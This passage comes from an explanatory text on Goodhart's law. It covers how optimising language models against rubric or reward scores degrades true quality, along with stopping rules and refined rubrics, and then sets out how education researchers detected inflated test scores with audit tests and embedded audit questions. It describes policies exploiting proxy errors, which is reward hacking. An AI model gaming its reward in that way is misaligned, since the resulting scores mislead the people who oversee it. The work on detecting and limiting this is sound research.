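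*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses other kinds of error. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1. To score above a threshold m, a worthless response needs an error above m, while a perfect response needs one above only m − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect response is to pass, for three kinds of error that are independent of quality.

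| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Here the normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the chance that the power-law error exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−2.5. Normal errors have a thin tail (very large ones are extremely rare), so a higher threshold favours good responses more and more. With exponential errors the advantage stays constant, and quality levels off. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, so nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error, which a worthless response is almost as likely to have as a perfect one. As the threshold rises, average quality therefore increases at first and then falls back to the average of unselected responses.

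Heavy-tailed error can thus eliminate the benefit of selection, but it makes the top responses worse than random ones only if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst responses. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected responses falls without limit. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, however, the score remains an excellent guide.

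*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies outcomes by what happens among the top-scoring responses as the threshold rises.

| Case | Average quality | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Approaches zero |
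| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not specified |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not specified |

By these definitions, the return to average quality under power-law error is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In their example of the strong case, large errors tend to accompany low quality, and quality falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. Whether heavier tails are worse therefore depends on how error and quality are related.

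A rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so its errors can't be arbitrarily large and these theorems don't apply to it directly. In the fever example, no error exceeds 0.9, but heavy selection still produces mostly dangerous answers because the worst answers have the largest error. For a rubric, the most important factor is which responses get the top scores.

### Errors among the best responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how much errors matter at different points on the scale. The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by an amount proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the response's score and a smaller τ means a weaker penalty. If the starting policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives the following shares.

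| KL distance in nats | Share of responses from the top tenth of starting scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.04 | 15% |
| 1.3 | 63% |
| 2.9 | 99% |

The policy soon produces hardly any poor responses, so mistakes in ranking them stop mattering and mistakes in ranking the best responses decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a score that reverses the order of the best responses can look acceptable when the policy has moved only a small distance and then fail badly, whereas one that ranks only the top 10% correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate distances. They assume that true quality is also evenly spread and that the score's errors only reorder responses.

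Rubrics are often weak in this region because two very good responses may meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4.1 pairs of responses and had it add criteria that told them apart. For one patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Some pairs came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and others from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the fullest version, several strong models supplied 16 responses per prompt, and each of four rounds compared the two responses with the highest scores so far.

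They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with each set of rubrics. The win rates show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained models' answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric scores ranked two responses in the same order as GPT-4.1 did, with ties counted as wrong.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses |
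|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair, weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair, stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs, several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Pairs from the stronger model improved agreement mainly on strong responses, and the policies improved too, as the theory suggests. But the rubrics that produced the best policy were slightly less accurate on strong responses than those in the row above, so this accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could favour policies that learned its biases. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria. In longer runs, the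 refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The section on varying which criteria are rewarded at each step returns to such curves.

### Finding the peak of a particular run

Developers cannot use any of these models to determine in advance when to stop a particular run. Gao and colleagues could locate their peaks because they had reference scores to estimate α and β. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n also requires reference scores for a sample of responses.

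Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that guarantees the target never falls, provided that the developer knows an upper limit for the angle between the score's direction and the target's. If the actual angle exceeds that limit, the guarantee fails. The rule can stop training earlier than necessary, because it stops as soon as any target within that limit might begin to fall. In their simulations, it prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

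Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer to a forecast. They used several human ratings of each item in a sample to estimate how much quality would improve at the start of optimisation and whether the improvement would soon slow. On summaries, translations and stories, this method predicted gains on new items better than assuming that quality would rise in proportion to √KL. They tested it only up to a KL of 0.10 nats and did not forecast a later peak or fall. When they trained an actual policy, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave at the same KL. A developer therefore has to keep measuring quality during the run, using the stopping signals described in the section on auditing language models trained on rubric scores.

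## Checking gains against a separate low-stakes test in schools

Since the late 1980s, education researchers have checked rewarded scores against independent measures of learning by comparing gains on a high-stakes test with gains on a low-stakes test of the same subject. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) calls this "audit testing" and suggests that states do it periodically.

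### Why auditors compare gains

Auditors compare changes in the two scores because their levels can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with inflation. The audit may have harder questions, and pupils may not try as hard on it. Let the average high-stakes score be S = Q + b, where Q is quality and b is the over-credit, as before, and let the average audit score be A = Q + a. Then

gain in S − gain in A = change in b − change in a

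When audit scores are too low by the same amount every year, the audit's error, a, is constant and cancels out, so the difference between the gains on the two tests equals the score inflation. If a changes, perhaps because pupils stop taking the audit seriously or weaker pupils stop sitting it, the estimate of inflation is wrong by the amount of that change.

To put the two tests on a common scale, researchers usually divide each change in the average score by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. A rise from 500 to 510 on a test with a standard deviation of 50 is therefore a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading from small classes in Tennessee. They avoid comparing the percentages of pupils who pass, because pass marks differ in difficulty and the percentage doesn't reflect changes among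 pupils well above or below the mark.

This reasoning assumes that the audit measures the right things. If S and A are weighted sums of the same elements of performance, and αᵢ is the audit's weight for element i, the difference between the gains is

ΔS − ΔA = (λ₁ − α₁)Δπ₁ + (λ₂ − α₂)Δπ₂ + … + (λₙ − αₙ)Δπₙ

This comparison is guaranteed to match the inflation formula only when the audit's weights equal the target weights. If pupils improve at fractions, which are part of the target and appear on the high-stakes test but not on the audit, the auditor will mistake some of that learning for inflation. If both tests omit geometry and teachers stop teaching it, the auditor will miss the loss.

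### The US national assessment

The usual audit for an American state test is NAEP, the low-stakes national test. The federal government first ran it in 1969–70 and began reporting state results in 1990. As Ho and Polikoff recount, states could choose whether to take part until the No Child Left Behind Act made participation every two years a condition of some federal funding.

Teachers would find it hard to prepare pupils for NAEP and would gain little from it. Only a sample of schools takes part, and no pupil, teacher or school receives a score. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more of the subject than one pupil could finish. It mixes multiple-choice questions with short answers and essays, and a national panel decides its content. Trained outsiders run the sessions instead of the pupils' own teachers, although in the state samples these outsiders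 may work for the local school district. Ho and Polikoff describe NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", since the published results let people compare states.

### An old test given again

In the late 1980s John Jacob Cannell reported that almost every American state claimed to be above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) tested pupils to look for the cause. They worked in a large, poor city district that they agreed not to name, and reported results for the third grade. Many districts had refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before the testing for fear of the political consequences.

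The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and a different one from 1987. It published each school's median score, and staff saw the test as high-stakes. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, which express achievement in years and months of schooling. A score of 3.7 was the national median for third-graders at the time of year the district tested.

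| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests. Teachers and pupils didn't know the new test, and its national norms were seven years newer than the old test's and harder to match. Scores then recovered, and much of the rise came between the first and second years. By 1990 the district's published results looked as good as they had in 1986.

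Koretz and colleagues then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result on the identical test. The simplest explanation is that schools had stopped preparing pupils for the old test and started preparing them for the new one. Pupils may not have known less mathematics than their predecessors, because the 1986 score was probably somewhat inflated too. After the old test's results were converted to more recent norms, the median school scored 3.7, about six months lower than on the new test in the same year. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one of them scored more than three years lower.

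The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the new test barely recovered after the change, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests once the norms matched. But its score on the old test had also fallen by about four months since 1986. A change in the pupils can't explain the falls, because the schools' ethnic make-up had hardly changed on average.

Pupils might have tried less hard on the researchers' test because it didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 other pupils a parallel form of the district's new test, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the district's testing. This form didn't count either, so low effort should have lowered these scores too. The median pupil scored 4.8 in mathematics, compared with 4.9 on the district's test, and the differences in reading and vocabulary were equally small. The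 check isn't conclusive, because recent practice could have raised scores and hidden some loss of effort, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects.

The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as the district's new test but in other formats, including open-ended questions. Open-ended questions tend to be harder for everyone, so the researchers first used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on one scale. Even then, pupils in the unnamed district scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the researchers' version. Because the content was the same, this gap suggests coaching on the form of the questions more than neglect of untested topics.

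### Texas and the problem of different content

Later researchers mostly used NAEP, which let them check whole states. Texas received the most attention because scores on its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were rated and, in some cases, paid.

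Klein and colleagues compared Texas's gains on NAEP and the TAAS over four-year periods. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations among white pupils and 0.15 among pupils of colour, while the TAAS gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose much more than reading scores, by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, and these gains clearly exceeded those in the rest of the country. The TAAS mathematics gains between 1994 and 1998 were larger still. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved on NAEP only slightly more than the nation did.

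The gap between black and white pupils also changed differently on the two tests. On the TAAS, it narrowed until it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which was large and grew slightly. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported preparing pupils for the TAAS more often, which could have inflated scores most where many pupils were poor or from minorities. The TAAS may also have been too easy for the best pupils to show any improvement, which would narrow the gap artificially. But this would also have held down the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than the gains on NAEP.

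Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. They correlated the schools' average scores.

| Pair of tests | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between schools |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and open-ended mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
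| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because averaging cancels out much of the random error. Here, schools' averages on the TAAS mathematics test were almost uncorrelated with their averages on another mathematics test. That could happen if schools differed greatly in how much they drilled for the TAAS, although 20 schools from one part of the state are too few to be sure.

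A state test may show larger gains than NAEP because the two cover different material. The TAAS followed Texas's curriculum, so it may have picked up learning that NAEP missed. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas from elsewhere, but they did not compare the two tests' questions in detail. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) made that comparison using data on individual questions. Differences in skills and format explained why fourth-graders improved more on the TAAS than on NAEP, but not the pattern for eighth-graders. Even the fourth-grade result doesn't rule out inflation. If pupils improved mainly at the kinds of question the TAAS used, the extra gain reflects real learning only to the extent that those skills matter outside the test.

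Jacob also found considerable inflation in several other states, including some with quite different testing systems.

### Chicago and the effort that pupils make

In Chicago, researchers could compare scores on the same test before and after its stakes rose. Studies of states usually can't do this because the state's test had high stakes throughout. In 1996–97 the city began to require pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who failed had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Schools with very low reading scores went on probation, and their staff risked dismissal. Pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which had no role in the new policy.

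Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used earlier trends and pupils' characteristics to predict Chicago's scores without the policy. By 2000, scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. Scores stayed fairly flat in Milwaukee, St. Louis and other Midwestern cities without such a policy. Chicago's scores on the state test were also rising, but in the third and sixth grades they had been rising before the policy and did not speed up afterwards. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends, the policy appeared to have had a slightly negative effect on them.

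Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's summary of the research for general readers, points out that the two tests showed roughly equal improvement over the 1990s. Comparing only the beginning and end of the decade would therefore suggest that the gains on the Iowa test were largely real. Only the yearly results show that the trend in Iowa scores changed when the stakes rose, so an auditor needs several measurements from before the change. Even these can mislead, because the state test had arguably mattered more to schools before 1996, when newspapers published its results every year, and its earlier gains may also have been inflated.

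Changes in effort are harder to rule out as an explanation for the diverging gains in Chicago than in the 1991 study. Klein and colleagues argued that low effort on NAEP shouldn't distort trends, because it should be about equally low every year. In Chicago, pupils had good reason to start trying harder on the Iowa test. Their effort on the state test might have risen too in the new climate, or fallen once teachers and pupils saw that test as irrelevant. If effort on the state test fell, the gains would have diverged even if the two tests had been identical.

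Pupils' answers to individual questions give some evidence that they tried harder. Before the policy, nearly 38% of pupils left at least one question blank on the Iowa mathematics test, although wrong answers carried no penalty. On the reading test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.6 percentage points in the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points in the last fifth, which suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer. Jacob calculated that guessing could account for only 10 to 15% of the gains, even if every newly answered question was a guess.

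It isn't obvious whether to count score gains from extra effort as inflation. A pupil who used to give up halfway was scoring below their ability, so the new score may be more accurate. But the gain still exaggerates how much the pupil learned, so an auditor who wants to measure learning should treat the part due to effort as inflation.

Effort doesn't explain why pupils improved more on some mathematics questions than on others. On identical forms of the test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for computation and number concepts and by 1.7 points for more complex skills, such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test put more weight on computation than the state test did, and computation is also easier to drill. In reading, pupils improved about equally on all kinds of question, so more of that gain may have come from effort and less from drilling.

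### Lax security as a rival explanation

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues that lax security, not high stakes, explains the gains. Teachers who have seen the questions, or who supervise their own pupils during the test, can raise scores even when the test has no consequences. If he is right, states should guard their tests better and need not lower the stakes.

The objection is reasonable because high-stakes tests and the tests used to audit them often differ in security as well as in stakes. For example, Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own classes, while NAEP used other staff. The district in the 1991 study is anonymous, so outsiders can't check how it handled its tests.

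But poor test security doesn't explain all the evidence. In the 1991 study, pupils did about as well on the parallel form as on the district's own form, so knowing particular questions in advance can't have helped them much. Chicago used the Iowa test both before and after 1996 and never repeated a form in consecutive years, yet scores rose sharply once they had consequences. Leaked questions should also have helped pupils with word problems as much as with arithmetic.

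Jacob's findings on cheating suggest that high stakes give teachers a reason to exploit weak test security. Classroom cheating in Chicago increased substantially under the new policy, although by one estimate the increase explained only a very small part of the gains. Tighter security would remove the inflation caused by cheating, but teachers could still drill the kinds of question they expect to come up.

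### When different pupils take the audit

A low-stakes test can itself show a false gain if weaker pupils stop taking it. This became a dispute in Kentucky, whose high-stakes test was the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Koretz and Barron's 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, examined whether the large gains on KIRIS reflected real learning. Education Next reports that the state gained substantially more on KIRIS than on the low-stakes NAEP.

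When Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP then rose between 1994 and 1998, critics questioned that gain too. The share of pupils who did not take NAEP, many of them because of disabilities, had grown from about 4% to 10%. According to a Hoover Institution account of the state's reforms, these exclusions best explain the improvement. If the additional 6% of pupils would have scored one standard deviation below the average, leaving them out would raise the average by about 0.06 standard deviations.

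Lauress Wise estimated what Kentucky's 1998 NAEP gain would have been had the exclusion rate stayed at its 1994 level. The state's fourth-graders had also taken KIRIS, the state test, in 1998, so Wise could use those results to estimate how the excluded pupils would have scored on NAEP. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, the adjusted gain was as large as the government had first reported. However, the adjustment depends on how well KIRIS scores predict NAEP scores. Pupils with disabilities could receive help on KIRIS, and if that help raised their scores, the results would overstate how well they would have done on NAEP.

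Excluding weak pupils from either test distorts the comparison. Leaving them out of the audit test, NAEP, raises the NAEP gain and so hides inflation in the state test. Klein and colleagues suspected that this had happened in Texas, where exclusions of pupils with disabilities rose while they fell nationally. Leaving weak pupils out of the high-stakes test has the opposite effect, making inflation look larger than changes in pupils' answers would justify. In Chicago, the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9% under the new policy, but Jacob found that this could explain only a small part of the gains.

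### Evidence of real learning

NAEP can also show that accountability improved teaching. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared changes in NAEP trends between states that already had school accountability before the federal act and states where it was new. If the act improved learning, scores should have risen more in the second group. They found that by 2007 the act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. They also found some gains in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low achievers, but no sign of any in reading. The act's penalties depended on state tests rather than NAEP, so drilling for the state tests can't easily explain the NAEP gains.

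The Education Next article also defends gains that don't carry over to another test. Koretz had written that better performance on a test's sample of questions is of no interest unless it shows greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objected that a child who gets better at adding fractions has learned something useful even if the child's scores on other tests don't move. Both points can be right, because reallocation can produce real gains on the tested material and still inflate the total score. A parent might reasonably welcome such a gain, but an official judging whether the city's schools are improving should discount it.

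### The newest estimate

Most of these studies examined places that had drawn attention for their large gains. To find the typical gap, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024. It used fourth- and eighth-grade results in reading and mathematics, leaving out the change from 2019 to 2022, which covered the pandemic. This gave 628 pairs of two-year trends. Only about half of all possible state trends were usable, because states had changed their tests so often or published so little about the results.

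On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The gap was 0.08 in two earlier studies, one of 4 states in the 1990s and the other of 26 states between 2003 and 2005. In the more recent years of the new study, scores on the average state test rose by 0.03 while NAEP scores fell by 0.02. The gap varied widely between periods, and in recent years it was somewhat larger in reading than in mathematics. Reading tests may differ more in content, because some state English tests cover skills that NAEP's reading test does not, so Reardon and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to inflation.

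They also found that NAEP's two-year trends have a reliability of 0.45, so only 45% of the variation in the states' measured trends reflects true differences between them. The rest is mostly sampling error, since NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. State tests cover nearly every pupil, but their trends have a reliability of only about 0.49 to 0.61, because each year's test has new questions and small errors in adjusting for their difficulty shift all the scores together.

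These errors make it hard to detect inflation in a single state. When the errors for both tests are combined, the difference between their two-year trends has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.08, larger than the average gap of 0.05. A state could show no gap despite typical inflation, or a gap of 0.10 without any inflation. Averaging hundreds of comparisons makes the estimate of the average gap much more certain, and a very large gap, such as the one in Texas, can be detectable in a single state. The section on designing a held-out audit for preference training covers the sample size a model audit needs.

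### What an inflated score can still reveal

State tests exaggerate progress on average, but they still help show which states improved more. If every state's gain were 0.05 too high, the states would still be in the right order, and subtracting 0.05 would correct each gain. The excess varies between states, but the true trends on state tests and NAEP still have a correlation of about 0.74 to 0.83.

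How much to trust a state's gain depends on how the analyst uses it. The table gives the typical error, in standard deviations, of several ways to estimate a state's true two-year change on NAEP for the more recent years. All the figures come from Reardon and colleagues except the one for the average of all states, which follows from their estimate of how much states truly differ.

| Estimate | Typical error |
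|---|---|
| The state test's gain as reported | 0.087 |
| The state test's gain minus the average excess | 0.074 |
| The state's measured NAEP change | 0.047 |
| The average NAEP change of all states | 0.040 |
| The state test's gain, adjusted toward the average | 0.033 |
| Both tests together, adjusted toward the average | 0.027 |

Subtracting the average excess from each state's gain helps only a little, because the excesses still differ between states. Adjusting toward the average works much better. This method predicts a state's NAEP change by taking the average NAEP change and adding about a quarter of the difference between the state's gain on its own test and the average gain on state tests. If a state's scores on its own test rose by 0.10 more than average, its predicted NAEP gain would be only about 0.026 above average.

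Much of this accuracy comes from assuming that states are similar. Giving every state the national average already produces a smaller error than using its own noisy NAEP result, and adding the state test then reduces the error from 0.040 to 0.033. The method also depends on the relationship between the tests staying the same. When reardon and colleagues predicted NAEP changes for years they had left out of the calculation, their predictions were accurate for 2022–24 but less accurate for two earlier periods.

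NAEP reports results for some large city districts as a whole but not for individual schools, so it can't show which schools inflated their scores. To find that out, researchers had to put audit questions in the state test itself.

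## Placing audit questions inside the graded test

In 2010, Koretz and Béguin proposed "self-monitoring assessments", in which states put audit questions into the high-stakes test itself and compare pupils' performance on them with their performance on the routine questions. The same pupils answer both sets in the same sitting, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with effort and exclusions that affect NAEP. It can also cover every grade the state tests, every year, whereas NAEP covers only three grades and skips some years.

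### Content and style audit questions

An audit question has to test something that matters to the target while avoiding patterns teachers can predict. Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways to do this.

A content audit question covers material that the routine questions leave out. For example, one of New York's mathematics standards required pupils to solve linear inequalities, including those that involve dividing by a negative number, but the state's tests had never covered that standard. An auditor could ask pupils to solve −2x < 6. The answer is x > −3, because dividing by −2 reverses the inequality sign. Pupils whose teachers skipped the topic would probably answer x < −3, so the question can reveal reallocation.

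A style audit question can reveal coaching by testing a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. If every graph on past tests showed a line rising from left to right, the auditor could ask for the slope of a falling line. Pupils who understand slope should manage both, but those who learned a routine for rising lines may not.

Koretz and Béguin cite some evidence that style matters this much. In a 2004 study of questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test for postgraduate courses, people generally did better on a close copy of another question than on one that used the same mathematics in a different style. They did worst on questions that looked like the original but required different mathematics, perhaps because the familiar appearance distracted them.

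As with a separate audit test, the audit questions may be harder than the regular ones, so the auditor needs to know how wide the score gap would have been without test preparation.

### How linking can hide inflation

States have a similar problem whenever they compare one year's test with the next. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, imagines giving Chicago's fifth-graders an entirely new test in 2011 and another in 2012. If the 2012 scores were higher, nobody could tell whether the pupils knew more or the questions were easier.

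Testing agencies usually solve this by linking the two years' tests with questions that appear in both. If pupils do better on the shared questions, the agency concludes that they have improved, but if they do better only on the new questions, it concludes that those questions were easier. The shared questions therefore determine the state's entire reported gain.

A simple version of the statistical model behind this gives the chance of a correct answer as

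P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the pupil's skill and β is the question's difficulty. (Many agencies also allow for guessing and for how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones.) Only the difference θ − β affects the answers, so adding 0.3 to every skill and every difficulty would predict exactly the same results. The agency gets around this by choosing an arbitrary scale in the first year and then assuming that the shared questions keep the same difficulty.

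Coaching breaks that assumption because it makes the shared questions easier without improving skill by the same amount. The table gives invented figures for a typical pupil.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True skill | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty of shared questions, after any coaching | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Shared questions answered correctly | 60% | 69% |
| Skill that the agency reports | 0.0 | 0.4 |
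| Difficulty of audit questions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Audit questions answered correctly | 50% | 52% |

The agency still assumes that the shared questions have a difficulty of −0.4. Pupils now answer 69% of them correctly, so the agency estimates their skill at 0.4. It reports a gain of 0.4, but the true gain is 0.1.

The auditor can catch the error if the audit questions were on the test in both years. Their difficulty was fixed at 0.0 in year 1, before teachers could prepare for the test, so the score of 52% on them in year 2 implies a skill of only 0.1. The difference of 0.3 is inflation.

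Now suppose that the audit questions first appear in year 2. The agency has already estimated pupils' skill at 0.4, so it explains the 52% by giving the audit questions a difficulty of 0.3. Both sets of questions then seem consistent with the same skill estimate, which hides the inflation. Several explanations fit the same data equally well, which Koretz and Béguin call the identification problem. Each row below predicts 69% on the shared questions and 52% on the audit questions in year 2.

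| Difficulty of audit questions | Effect of coaching on shared questions | True gain in skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Pupils may have improved greatly, improved slightly or become worse. More pupils would not help, because the explanations would still make identical predictions.

Agencies check their shared questions, but Koretz explains that the usual check can't detect this problem. Agencies compare each question's difficulty in the two years and drop any that changed very differently from the rest. If coaching makes all the shared questions easier by about the same amount, none stands out.

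Keeping the shared questions secret doesn't prevent this either. Neal reports that in many testing systems at least 20% of a year's questions come from the previous year's test, which gives teachers a reason to obtain old copies. Even teachers who never see the shared questions can prepare pupils for them by coaching for the routine questions, because good linking practice requires the shared questions to resemble the whole test in miniature.

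Neal suspects that this happened in the American exam for accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. The institute that runs the exam said that its scoring kept the standard constant, so a higher pass rate meant that candidates were better prepared. In 2011 it changed the section's computer format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in a year. Neal infers that candidates had learned techniques for the old format. An unfamiliar screen could also lower the marks of well-taught candidates, which weakens this inference, but the fall does suggest that format considerably affected a score meant to measure knowledge of the rules.

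### When to add the audit questions

If an auditor adds questions when the testing program begins, they can measure the questions' difficulty before any coaching, but they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Waiting lets them study several years of tests and preparation books, but by then coaching may already have shifted the scale. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this trade-off differently.

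| Design | Solves the identification problem? | Keeps the element of surprise? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | Yes | Mostly no, because the same questions return every year |
| Rotated from the start | Yes | Partly, because the questions change each year |
| Added later | No | Yes, when the questions first appear |
| Both combined | Yes, if the original audit questions remain uncoached | Yes, for the later questions |
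| Added later, with an outside group | Yes, if the outside group responds to the questions in the same way | Yes, when the questions first appear |

Fixed audit questions suit a test whose designers know what it will neglect, for instance because almost all its questions will use the same format. Teachers have little reason to prepare for a few unusual questions that share no obvious pattern. The state could also give the audit questions to only a sample of pupils in the first year, so that most teachers would not have seen them before the second year.

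To rotate the audit questions, the agency gives several sets alongside the first test so it can place them all on one scale, then uses one set each year. Rotation covers more of the possible weak points than a single set would. The sets must differ in their incidental features, or teachers who have seen one set could coach pupils for the others.

Questions added later will probably be better targeted, but they can't measure the inflation that built up before then, which may be most of the total, since scores often inflate fastest in a test's first few years. They can still reveal further inflation. In the example above, if coaching made the shared questions easier by another 0.2 in year 3, the auditor would see the gap between the two sets widen by 0.2 but would not know about the original 0.3.

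The combined design keeps some of the original audit questions and uses them to put later ones on the original scale. If teachers have learned to coach pupils for the original questions, the resulting error carries over to the later ones. This design also takes up the most space on the test.

Pupils in another state who have not prepared for this test can supply the missing comparison by answering both the shared questions and the audit questions. In the example, they would find the audit questions harder by 0.4, which is the true difference in difficulty. The state's own pupils show a gap of 0.7, so the auditor can attribute the remaining 0.3 to coaching.

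However, schools elsewhere have little to gain from taking part, and their curriculum may differ. Their pupils may also not try hard on a test that doesn't count. This matters most if they give up on some kinds of question more than others. Koretz and Béguin know of one high-school trial in which most pupils left difficult written-answer questions blank. If low effort made the audit questions look 0.2 harder than they are, the outside group's gap would be 0.6, and the auditor would find 0.1 of inflation instead of 0.3.

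One might instead use the audit questions for linking. Koretz considers this but notes that the questions must be unusual enough to escape coaching without being so unusual that teachers remember them. Unusual questions would probably also make the link less precise, and nobody had tested whether it would work.

### Comparing groups when the total is unknown

Even without a common scale, an auditor can check whether the gap between scores on routine and audit questions is wider in schools that had more reason to coach. Suppose the gap is 0.9 in schools whose scores rose fast and 0.6 elsewhere. The unknown difficulty of the audit questions affects both gaps equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and the difference of 0.3 suggests that scores are more inflated in the first group. This method can't detect inflation that is the same everywhere. It also fails if the audit questions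 are harder for one group for some reason other than coaching.

Koretz and Barron used this logic in their 1998 report on Kentucky. They had no purpose-built audit questions, so they compared new questions with reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools with large gains. They found no such relationship in reading. Koretz and Béguin think the method probably underestimated the problem, because the new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching would have helped with both.

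### The New York pilots

The first trials of self-monitoring assessments took place in New York in 2010 and 2011, using the state's mathematics tests for the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. Koretz and colleagues chose New York because they already knew that scores there were inflated. The average eighth-grade score had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP, and officials had publicly called the results misleading. The trials could therefore test the method, since audit questions that detected no inflation there probably didn't work.

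Koretz and colleagues wrote or selected four kinds of audit question, one for each stage at which a test becomes narrower than its target.

| Where the test narrows | What the audit question covers | Example of the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| The standards omit part of the subject | Material from NAEP or Massachusetts that the state's standards leave out | Topics that appear only in NAEP's framework |
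| The tests skip a standard | A standard that has never come up | Solving linear inequalities |
| The standard's wording is narrow | A slightly broader version of the same skill | A standard limited to the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines |
| The questions repeat | Other content or another presentation within the same standard | A standard on moving and resizing shapes, tested only with rotations |

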